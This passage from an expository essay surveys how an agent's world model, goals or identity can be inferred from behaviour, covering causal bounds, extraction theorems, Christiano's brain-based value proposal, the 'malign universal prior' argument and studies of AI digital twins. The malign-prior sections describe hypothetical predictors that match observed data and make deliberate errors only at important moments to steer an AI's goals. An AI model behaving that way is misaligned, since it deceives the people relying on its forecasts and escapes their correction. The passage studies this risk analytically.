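In the medical example, this means the observer can't exclude either treatment unless more than half the patients in the record had blood pressure at level 1. If 90 per cent were at level 1, and all of them recovered with B and none with A, B's smallest possible advantage would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and the observer could exclude A. By contrast, Anna never plays Black in the record, so without further assumptions the record excludes almost nothing about what she believes would work with Black.

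### How further assumptions change the bounds

These bounds cover every internal model that fits, however unlikely. An observer who weights the models by simplicity could still make a forecast when the bounds exclude nothing. This would help little in the medical example, since models V and W take about the same space to write down, but simplicity may strongly favour one model in other cases.

Causal assumptions can help more. In the record, patients with blood pressure at level 1 always recover with B and recover half the time with A. If the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect the same recovery rates in patients on the drug and choose B. Bellot and colleagues find that weaker assumptions of this kind also narrow the bounds. Records from several settings help too, if the AI is grounded in all of them.

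Other changes make the AI harder to predict. If its beliefs about the training setting may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If instead the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the observed measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure indicates health, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI's idea of health may be unrelated to the observed measure, both bounds fall to −1.

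The bounds are also −1 if the AI learns that something about the setting has changed but not how it has changed. In that case, no record, however long, can rule out any decision. Some beliefs stay hidden even within the training setting, such as whether the AI considers a decision fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the record always fits both an AI that considers its decision perfectly fair and one that believes the outcomes would differ considerably.

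### Watching when an agent changes its mind

Behaviour reveals more about an agent that stays competent when its circumstances change. A thermostat that normally controls a heater will make a cold room colder if somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead. An agent that coped with every such change would need to know which parts of its world affect which others. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem based on this idea.

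Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose that treatment A can work only when the factor is absent, and then cures a share a of patients. Treatment B can work only when it is present, and then cures a share b. An experimenter makes the factor present in a share α of cases and tells the agent. The agent does best to choose A until

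$$(1-\alpha)\,a = \alpha\, b$$

and to choose B after that. If it switches when α reaches two thirds, a must be twice b. The experimenter has learned something about the agent's picture of medicine just by watching when it changed its mind.

By repeating this with different pairs of interventions, the experimenter can find out which variables affect which others, and how strongly. The recovered model is exact if the agent always responds optimally. If the agent's regret is small, the model's errors are at most roughly proportional to it. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score.

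This does not contradict the result about the medical AI. Bellot and colleagues use behaviour in the training setting to predict the AI's choice after an intervention. The 2024 theorem starts with the agent's choices under a whole family of interventions, including ones that hide some of its observations. An observer with that information would already know what the medical AI does when patients take the second drug.

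The theorem also requires the observer to know the agent's goal. Levine points out that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same actions.

### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an observer can learn from an agent that pursues many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or it can be a choice between two such sequences. The agent may fail often, as long as its chance of success at each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

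The observer learns about the environment by giving the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and the observer wants to know how often. The agent's goal is to commit to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most k times or more than k times, and then pull the lever 100 times. A competent agent commits to the likelier outcome. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, the door opens on about 30 per cent of pulls.

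In this way, the observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals it equally well if it can handle 501 steps. The error is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, the error with the perfect 51-step agent can be about two percentage points, twice the probability itself.

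Inferring these probabilities requires an agent with goals that extend beyond its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing definite about any of them, even if it always makes the best choice. At most, its choices show which of two actions is more likely to work, without showing how likely either is.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error was still low, and as the agents became able to handle longer goals, it fell about as fast as the theorem would predict. The original proof also requires an agent that sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial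 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomness.

"Contain" in the title means only that the agent's policy holds enough information to reconstruct the environment. The theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, since a huge table of the right responses would pass the same test. The reconstructed model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes about it. To recover the agent's beliefs, including false ones, the observer has to assume that the agent acts almost optimally given those beliefs. The same procedure then gives the agent's own model of the world.

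### What the extraction methods require

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three methods, each of which derives one of a policy, a goal and a model of the world from the other two. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning (the standard method of inferring goals from behaviour) finds the goal, and their own method finds the model. An observer of a real person has at best a small part of the policy, and must get the rest from background knowledge.

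The two extraction theorems also require far more information about the policy than a record normally contains. The 2024 theorem requires the agent's exact response to every intervention in a large family. As of September 2026, Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if the observer saw only single actions sampled from the policy. The 2025 theorem requires that the observer can give the agent new goals and that the agent pursues each of them competently. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so even a few questions about each would require thousands of goals.

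A developer can do this with an AI system by giving it any number of goals and restarting it from the same state each time, but nobody can do it with Anna. The record of her life contains only the goals she happened to have, and we don't know exactly what most of them were. She also learned from each attempt, so a second attempt would not have tested the same policy.

Even a perfect extraction from a competent agent would mostly recover facts about the world. If Anna regularly caught trains and found her way around a large city, she must have known a good deal about timetables and streets, but an observer can learn about those without her. Her mistakes and preferences are part of what distinguishes her from other competent people. In the competence theorems, mistakes are a source of error and preferences are assumed as given.

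## Defining a person as the simplest program that fits the data

A developer who can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes could ask the person what an AI should do. In 2012 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an extreme version of this idea. He would define one particular human mathematically, imagine giving that human unlimited time and computing power to work out what would be best, and make an AI follow the conclusion. His proposal is still the most explicit attempt to specify an individual through a universal prior.

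The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. It specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

### From a brain scan to a goal

The proposal starts with measurements of someone's brain. An imaginary brute-force search then goes through all possible models for one that explains them. In a later comment on the LessWrong post *Human minds are fragile*, Christiano described the principle as taking "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". If the record contains inputs i₁ to iₙ and outputs o₁ to oₙ, this model is

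$$H=\arg\min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) : U(p,\,i_1\ldots i_n)=o_1\ldots o_n\}$$

Suppose that experimenters scan Anna's brain while she reads questions on a screen and types answers. The questions are the inputs, and the scans and answers are the outputs. The data and the choice of reference machine determine H, the simplest program that fits the data, though no general method can find it. In principle, one could predict Anna's answer to a new question by giving H that question as its next input. Real scans are noisy, so a practical version would let a program get some measurements wrong but count the bits needed to correct them as part of its length.

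Christiano then puts H in an imaginary environment with an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program. In the discussion of his announcement, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), he said that H would probably begin by making a pleasant place to live and creating companions, such as copies of itself or people from simulated worlds like Earth. After as much thought as it needs, H outputs a single number, which the AI's goal is to maximise. The AI can affect the number because H may simulate the AI and base the number on how it behaves.

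Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets people state their objections precisely. He thought his proposal was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if pursued without restrictions.

The AI would reason about H without ever running the search for H, much as a mathematician reasons about a number too large to compute. Christiano argued that if people can work out that H would disapprove of torture, an AI that reasons as well as they do can too. One reader objected that the definition could instead contain only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, and begin with a search for the data that match it. This would still single out H, but an AI that could not break the hash would learn nothing from it about H's view of torture. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the models that people already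 have of one another, or ask people. The reader doubted that an AI with limited computing power could do this before it had a usable model of a human.

Other readers worried about what centuries in such an environment would do to someone. H might become resentful, lose interest in the task or decide that only simulated people matter. Christiano himself pointed out that H would soon realise that its situation was hypothetical, which might change its views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) adds that the designers would make ethical choices without noticing. For example, a model that never gets hungry might think more clearly but have less sympathy for people who suffer.

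Even a perfect model of Anna would face these problems. But they also show that the proposal needs H to reproduce her in a situation far from anything in the data, since no record could show how she behaves after a century with an infinite computer.

*Human minds are fragile* raises the possibility that small errors in the model would produce a very different person, as a small brain injury sometimes does. Christiano thought this sensitivity should make people easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model would soon make wrong predictions and the data would rule it out. This is a good answer for errors that show up in the record, but it does not apply to a program that fits the whole record without modeling Anna's brain at all.

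### A universe and a pointer

Christiano (2011) had warned about such programs in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before he published the proposal. The shortest program that fits someone's behaviour may describe the physics of a whole universe and then point to the person inside it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four kinds of program that could predict what a human types next.

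| What the program simulates | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Anna and her surroundings | The details of her brain and her room |
| The whole Earth | The state of the Earth at some moment, and which person is Anna |
| The whole universe from its beginning | The laws of physics, the initial conditions, and where to find Anna's typing |
| Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | That universe's laws and initial conditions, and where to read the inhabitants' output |

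Xu thinks the program for the whole universe may well be shorter than either of the first two, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth or a brain is in now. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so simulating billions of years before reaching Anna does not reduce this program's weight.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so about 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre at one second. If the laws of physics take 8,000 bits, as one of titotal's readers estimated, and the initial conditions and a rule for turning particle motions into keystrokes take another 100,000, the total is under 110,000 bits. Using Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for a person's memory, a direct model of Anna would be about 9,000 times as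 long, and its weight under the universal prior would be negligible.

This comparison assumes a deterministic universe that began simply. If chance events helped make Anna who she is, the universe program must also record their outcomes, which could take nearly as many bits as describing her directly. It would then save only the bits needed to describe what physics explains about people in general.

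The direct model, a simplified model of Anna's brain, gets some measurements wrong, and correcting each error takes extra bits. An exact simulation of a deterministic universe gets them all right without corrections, so its advantage grows as the record gets longer and more detailed.

Which of these programs is chosen doesn't matter for forecasting, but it matters a great deal for Christiano's purpose, because H must respond to inputs that never occurred. The universe program can fit the record perfectly while ignoring its input, since it simulates the experimenters who asked the recorded questions. If H is this program and someone asks it what Anna would do with an infinite computer, it may print whatever Anna actually typed next, such as a shopping list.

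The experimenters could reduce this problem by choosing their questions at random. If a physically random process generates 1,000 questions of 100 bits each, a program that ignores its input needs an extra 100,000 bits to store them. A program that puts its input on Anna's simulated screen would be shorter if the rule for doing so took fewer than 100,000 bits. But the rule would only have to work for short questions on a laboratory screen, and the data would not determine what it does when the input describes an entirely new world.

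### Simulators with aims of their own

In the last row of the table, somebody else controls the answers. Christiano also warned in his 2011 post that this could happen, because the shortest program might contain a simulator with its own aims who can alter what the simulated person says. In 2016 he argued more generally that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that such simulators could control a large share of its forecasts. Xu's post describes that argument in detail.

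Xu first claims that very short programs can produce intelligent life. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes to the shortest version for a starting pattern and 2 more for a rule about which cell to read and how often, for a total of about 16. To be safe, he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent inhabitants. The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody knows whether any eight-by-eight pattern leads to intelligence. But a universe with simple laws did produce us, so the general claim is plausible.

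The inhabitants would then have to notice that their universe has a short description. If it does, some short programs simulate it and print what happens at one place, so the inhabitants can affect the universal prior's forecasts by controlling that place. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. By moving iron, we could make this program print anything we liked. The program would have little weight in the prior because it is so specific, but a civilisation could look for the places that are simplest for a program to read from and control those.

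The inhabitants also need a motive. They might want to influence other universes in which somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision. Christiano's proposal would be an obvious target, since it would give an AI a permanent goal based on the universal prior. Xu considers a last-resort plan of this kind and concludes that the resulting goal would probably represent the preferences of some simulated universe. Most civilisations might have no interest in such a project, but if one in 1,000 tried it, specifying one that did would add only about 10 bits to the program's length.

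Finally, the simulators' output has to fit Anna's record. They would simulate our universe, print exactly what the experimenters observed, and change the answers only when H is in its imaginary environment. Xu argues that this switch doesn't require extra bits, as it did for the dishonest trader, because the simulators work out for themselves when to make it. Their program contains only the laws and initial conditions of their universe and a place to read the output.

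### Comparing the lengths

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong. Dai assumes that the real Anna and the simulators live in universes with the same laws L but different initial conditions I. The shortest programs for the two cases then have lengths of roughly

$$\text{real: }\; K(L)+K(I_{\text{real}}\mid L)+K(\text{pointer to Anna}\mid L, I_{\text{real}})$$

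$$\text{simulated: }\; K(L)+K(I_{\text{sim}}\mid L)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid L, I_{\text{sim}})$$

The simulators' technology and plans don't appear in the second sum, because they develop as the program runs. If the initial conditions are about equally complex, the result depends on the two pointers.

Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but changed his mind partly because of these pointers. Under the universal prior, a string of observations could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star. The program for the real universe must therefore use some of its bits to specify that the data come from equipment used by an intelligent being. The simulators care only about places where somebody makes decisions, so they need no extra bits for most of this information.

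The simulators can narrow their choice further. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the simulators' own universe is simple, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Simulators who ignore all other universes and decisions save between 30 and 40 bits. Christiano's definition takes only the simplest program, so even a one-bit advantage would give them complete control.

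But simulators who make even small mistakes lose far more bits than they save. Suppose Anna's brain scans contain a billion bits, and the simulators' forecasts give each correct bit a probability of 99.9 per cent. They lose about 1.4 million bits, more than ten times the length of the universe program in the earlier example, while a program that computes the real universe exactly loses none. The need to match a rich record is therefore the weakest step in the argument. The simulators would need an almost perfect simulation of our world's history up to the experiment, which they could probably run only if their own universe contained far more computing power than ours. Xu acknowledges that precise historical data would increase the computing power they need, and answers that some universes might have enough.

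Xu's point about richer data supports the opposite conclusion. He estimates that the observations behind any important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. Programs that fit them must then be about a million bytes long, and describing a universe with intelligent inhabitants takes at most 1,000 of those bytes. The simulators' universe would therefore add little to the total length, but their program would not necessarily be shorter than an honest one.

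One objection is that the inhabitants of a universe could control only complicated places in it. A simple rule for reading the Game of Life might start at the first step, long before anyone has evolved. Xu replies, following Christiano, that honest programs have the same difficulty, because they must also start reading at a particular moment, when Anna's record begins. Another objection is that simulators with different aims might cancel one another out. Xu suggests that they could take turns at random. If 100 civilisations each interfered with a probability of 1 per cent, each could expect a hundredth of the benefits.

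nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is incomputable, so nobody inside a program can use it or simulate anyone else using it. One reader of nostalgebraist's post answered that the simulators only need a more efficient method than the predictor they hope to influence, and that many problems have both fast and slow solutions. For Christiano's proposal the answer seems right, because the AI would only reason about H, and the simulators could do the same.

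### Penalties for slow programs

Programs that simulate universes are short but extremely slow, so a prior that favours fast programs might exclude them. One such prior, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a clockwork universe that took 10^120 steps to simulate, this would add only about 400 bits, compared with the billion bits in a direct model of Anna's memory. The penalty for simulating quantum physics exactly could be far larger, because an ordinary computer seems to need exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. The speed prior might therefore exclude our own universe but keep a clockwork one whose inhabitants simulate us.

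A strict time limit would work better. One of Wyeth's readers proposed considering only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time. The usual regret bound still holds relative to any predictor that meets both limits. The designers could choose a time limit that lets a program simulate one brain but not a universe, which would give a direct model of Anna a chance of being the simplest allowed program that fits the data.

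Another reader replied that the surviving programs might not correspond to anything real. The limit would exclude the true laws of physics, and the best remaining program might be a clever general predictor with its own goals. It could predict accurately for any length of time and save its few deliberate errors for when they mattered, without exceeding the regret bound. This reader offered about $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bound would rule this out. The objection is correct about the bound, but it is unknown whether such a predictor would be shorter than an ordinary model of a brain.

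Xu also discusses making the reference machine depend on precise historical data, so that simulators could find out which machine we use only by simulating our history in detail. This would make it harder for them to target us, but the simplest program that fits the data could still be a program for the real universe that ignores its input.

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that none of these changes addresses the cause of the problem. She expects it to affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Each of those hypotheses needs both a physics and a "bridge rule" that links the physics to what the reasoner sees. Simulators can make their bridge rule simple by putting the data wherever their universe is easiest to read.

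Wyeth came to a similar view of the cause. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction leaves the predictor out of the world, so it assigns little probability to its observations coming from a computer that somebody built. We know that they do and find this unsurprising, but under the universal prior it is a strange coincidence that simulators would explain well. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. He lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet, such as evolving intelligent life quickly, having enormous computing power and containing beings who care about other universes. He also argues that simulators who interfere only at important moments must lose weight as such moments pass without interference. Dai answers that they could keep starting new simulations from the real history, so their total weight need not fall.

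### Whether the definition finds Anna

Wyeth's argument about lost weight applies to a forecaster who keeps receiving data. Christiano's definition uses a fixed record, and everything H does after the record ends is hypothetical. If H contained simulators who had waited until then to act, no later observation would expose them. The convergence theorems give no protection either, because they also assume that data keeps arriving.

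With the plain universal prior, the definition therefore probably does not pick out Anna in the sense Christiano needed. The simulators may well fail, since they would have to match her record almost perfectly. But a direct model of her brain is even less likely to be selected if our universe is deterministic and has a short description. The program most likely to be selected is then one that contains the real Anna in full detail but has no reliable way to put her in a new situation.

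Designers could improve the definition by asking random questions, limiting the programs' running time and specifying how inputs reach the brain. Each change uses knowledge about people and physics to exclude programs that fit the data, so the result would depend less on simplicity and more on the designers' judgement about what a person is.

Christiano later wrote that other approaches had mostly replaced this way of modelling a person, and that realistically it had never been necessary. He recommended using imperfect descriptions of people only to point an AI towards what they want, for example by telling it to ask them when the time comes. This would suit an AI that serves living people, but it would not help anyone hoping to recover Anna from her records after her death.

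## Experiments with approximate universal predictors and with copies built from records

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so researchers have built computable systems modelled on it and measured how well they predict. Others have made copies of people from interviews and questionnaires, and copies of AI models from their outputs, using methods that draw little on Solomonoff's work. None of these experiments can confirm or refute the convergence theorems. The predictors show how closely a real computer can approximate Solomonoff induction, and the copies show how well a system with extensive prior knowledge can imitate a person or model from a short record.

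### AIXI on a workstation

To choose an action, AIXI weighs every program that fits its history and searches every possible future. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces both steps with methods that run on an ordinary workstation. Instead of all programs, its agent averages over simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, at most 96 in the experiments. An existing algorithm, context tree weighting, computes this average quickly and gives simpler models more weight. To plan, the agent simulates a random sample of futures, with more samples for actions that have scored well so far. The smallest test, a corridor of four cells, has about a million possible futures over ten steps, and 250 samples per action were enough for nearly perfect play.

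The nine tests also included noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby objects. The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. It came close to the best possible play in every game except Pac-Man, for which nobody knows the best possible play. But it learned slowly, and needed five million rounds of experience for the poker game.

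In one test, the agent had to predict a rock-paper-scissors opponent that chose at random, except that it always repeated rock after winning with rock. The agent exploited this habit almost perfectly after 10,000 rounds. For comparison, suppose the habit takes 50 more bits to describe than purely random play. The opponent wins with rock about once in seven rounds against someone who chooses at random, and each repetition is three times as likely under the habit as under pure chance. An ideal reasoner would therefore consider the two explanations equally likely after about 220 rounds, and 50 more rounds would put the odds at around 2,000 to 1 in favour of the habit. The comparison is rough, because the real agent also had to learn how the game encodes moves and rewards as bits. Much of the difference probably comes from the agent's kind of model, which has to learn separately what follows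 each pattern of recent bits.

The usual bound on prediction errors still holds for this agent, but only relative to the models in its mixture. If the opponent's choice depended on a move from a hundred rounds ago, none of those models would contain the rule, and the bound would guarantee little. A successor, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), adapts context tree weighting so that designers can more easily build in background knowledge.

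### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict as M would. Random programs output strings with the frequencies that M assigns, so a network that minimizes average log loss on such strings must match those frequencies.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each one for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. Each network was trained on about 64 million strings of up to 256 symbols. In theory, the networks' forecasts converge to those of the normalised M as the limits on programs, running time and string length are removed. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right forecasts and that training will find them,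 which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

Nobody can calculate M's loss, so it was not possible to measure how close the networks came to M. The networks were instead compared with a loose upper bound on that loss, calculated from the program that generated each string. Every network had a lower loss than this bound, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. Strings from longer programs were harder to predict, as one would expect from a predictor that favours short programs.

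A more exact test used simpler random sources, for which context tree weighting gives the ideal forecast. The largest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched that forecast on strings of 256 symbols. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses without being programmed to. But the transformers failed on strings of 1,024 symbols, where an older type of network did better. They had learned the ideal method only for strings of the length they were trained on. Networks trained on random programs did slightly better on other tasks, such as reversing a string, which suggests that some of what they had learned was general.

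### What an approximation loses

Putnam's argument implies that no computable approximation keeps M's guarantee of eventually succeeding on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg therefore thinks researchers would do better to examine the specific biases of their methods than to appeal to a universal ideal.

How much an approximation loses depends on whether one looks at all environments together or at a single one, according to a result by Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose that a trained predictor's total log loss, averaged over everything the ideal mixture might generate, is at most η bits above the ideal. In an environment with prior weight w, the predictor's expected total squared error is then at most about

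$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term is much like Solomonoff's bound, and the second accounts for approximation. For a 1,000-bit agent, η would have to be below about 10⁻²⁹⁸ bits to keep the second term as small as the first, which no real training process could achieve.

A predictor can have a low average loss and still predict a particular agent badly. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening of a sequence a probability of one in a billion. A predictor could copy the ideal everywhere else and toss a coin for the million bits that follow this opening. Its average loss would rise by at most 0.001 bits, because hardly any sequence begins this way. But for an agent that always begins this way, the predictor would make a million useless forecasts. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow errors as large as the formula permits, up to a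 constant factor.

However, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η when averaged over environments by their prior weights. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly on one unusual environment. Anna is one such environment, so a model's average score over many people is weak evidence of how well it predicts her.

Training on more relevant data reduces the problem. If a share λ of the training data comes from a particular family of environments, the average loss from approximation in that family grows only in proportion to η/λ, however rare the family was before. If 1 per cent of the training data came from chess players like Anna, the factor would be about 100 instead of astronomical. The guarantee would still apply only to the average player in the family, not to Anna herself.

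### Language models as universal predictors

Large language models predict the next word or word fragment in a text, so people compare them to Solomonoff's predictor. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to prove a formal version of this comparison. They use the fact that any predictor can compress text, because a standard coding method stores a passage of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The compressed passage, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints the passage. The universal prior M adds up the weights of all programs that print it, so the total weight of programs of this one kind can't exceed M. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises that total. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates M.

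The same argument works for much worse predictors. Laplace's rule also compresses some strings, so it gives a total below M, and any improvement to the rule would raise that total. The proof does not show that a language model's total is close to M. Wan and Mei also exclude the model's length from the count by building the model into the reference machine. A model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 16 bits each would add 128 billion bits, which is too large a constant to ignore when the record is short.

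Their experiments instead compared two ways of choosing ten worked examples of a task, such as recognising spam, to give to four small language models. In all 12 comparisons, models did better with the examples on which they had been least confident of the right answer than with those on which they had been most confident, by between 0.1 and more than 13 percentage points. This finding is useful, but one doesn't need Solomonoff's theory to expect a learner to gain more from examples it finds hard.

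Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, borrow only the idea of weighting explanations by simplicity. A language model proposes six rules for a small grid puzzle. Each rule's weight is its brevity score multiplied by the share of grid squares it predicts correctly, and the weighted rules vote on the answer. The longest rule scores zero for brevity, so it has no vote even if it is the only correct one. Under the universal prior, a long rule that fits the data always keeps some weight. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal, and that no scoring can help if the language model never proposes the right rule.

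A language model is useful for copying people partly because, unlike a universal prior, it starts with much of the general knowledge about people that an observer of Anna would otherwise have to gather. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that language models learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote, while random programs need not produce anything relevant to human tasks.

### A thousand interviews

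Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a language model's general knowledge to imitate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in questionnaires and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave the model one person's interview at a time and asked it to answer as that person.

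The table shows results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes. The results come from a revised version of the study that uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides each score by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

| Source of the answers | Correct | Relative to participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
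| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Language model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The original version of the study became known for a score of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of personalities, explains that this figure is on the relative scale. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because giving the most common answer to every question scores 75 per cent on that scale (second row) without any information about the participants. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between this baseline and the participants' own consistency the model covers. With both the interview and the other survey answers, it covers about two thirds.

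Even a relative score of 100 per cent would not mean a perfect copy. Suppose that someone answers a yes-or-no question at random and says yes 80 per cent of the time. Two of this person's answers agree 68 per cent of the time. A copy that always says yes, and so never reproduces the person's noes, is right 80 per cent of the time, which gives it a relative score of 118 per cent.

The interviews contain information about the individual. Given only demographic facts, the model matched the real person 61 per cent of the time and a generic imitation, which had no information about the person, 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic imitation 64 per cent.

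The model needed surprisingly little text to predict participants' answers. An average transcript has 6,491 words, or about 36,000 bits at one bit per character. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. It fell to 68.7 per cent when they replaced the transcript with a summary, so the participants' way of speaking mattered much less than what they said. The transcript directly contains the answer to about one question in ten, and some evidence for the answer to four more in ten. For example, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

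This is consistent with the earlier counts, which suggested that a person's record is far too short to reconstruct a mind. If each of the 150 questions had three possible answers, all the answers together would contain at most 238 bits. A transcript of 36,000 bits can easily contain most of that information, though it is more than 2,000 times smaller than the 10 megabytes Turchin allows for the unique and valuable part of a person's memory.

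The interviews did not improve the model's predictions in the games. Participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner, and the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. With demographic facts alone, the model's average error was 0.27. With the interview and survey answers it was 0.29, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model predicted choices closer to the most profitable ones than those people actually made, and more information about them didn't correct this. Reproducing a person requires knowing how they act on their values when money or reputation is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values without revealing how people act on them in such situations.

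### Digital twins and new tasks

A digital twin is an AI imitation of one real individual. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a public data set that lets anyone build and test such twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, including classic experiments on human bias. Each person answered the questions over four sessions, which took an average of 2.4 hours in total. Twins built from these answers scored 72 per cent on questions that the researchers had held back, or 88 per cent relative to the participants' own consistency.

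*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of the twins. People from the same group returned for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin received all of its human's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and then did the same tasks.

Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 scores 0.833. A twin can score high even without any information about its human. If half of the participants answer 3 and the other half 5, a twin that answers 4 for everyone also scores 0.833. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the humans' answers and their twins' answers. This shows whether people who gave higher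 answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the language model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from general knowledge about people. Compared with the demographic facts alone, the full record raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. The record did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, so a prediction based on a twin's answer would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The twins were also too similar to one another and leaned towards the stereotypes of their demographic groups.

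The way researchers calculate a correlation can hide this weakness. Peng and colleagues note that the original interview study reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. Most people agree more strongly that honesty matters than that taxes are too low, so a twin that gave every question its average answer would correlate well with almost anybody, even though its answers would contain nothing that distinguishes Anna from her neighbours.

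The two projects used different records, questions and language models, so comparing their scores can't show which of these matters most. But both fit a pattern in which interviews helped most with opinions on subjects that participants had discussed or that were closely related to what they had said, and records helped much less with choices in unfamiliar tasks. In those tasks, the imitation depends more on the model's assumptions about how people behave. The theorems about predicting agents in new settings give a reason to expect this pattern.

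### Predicting people in general

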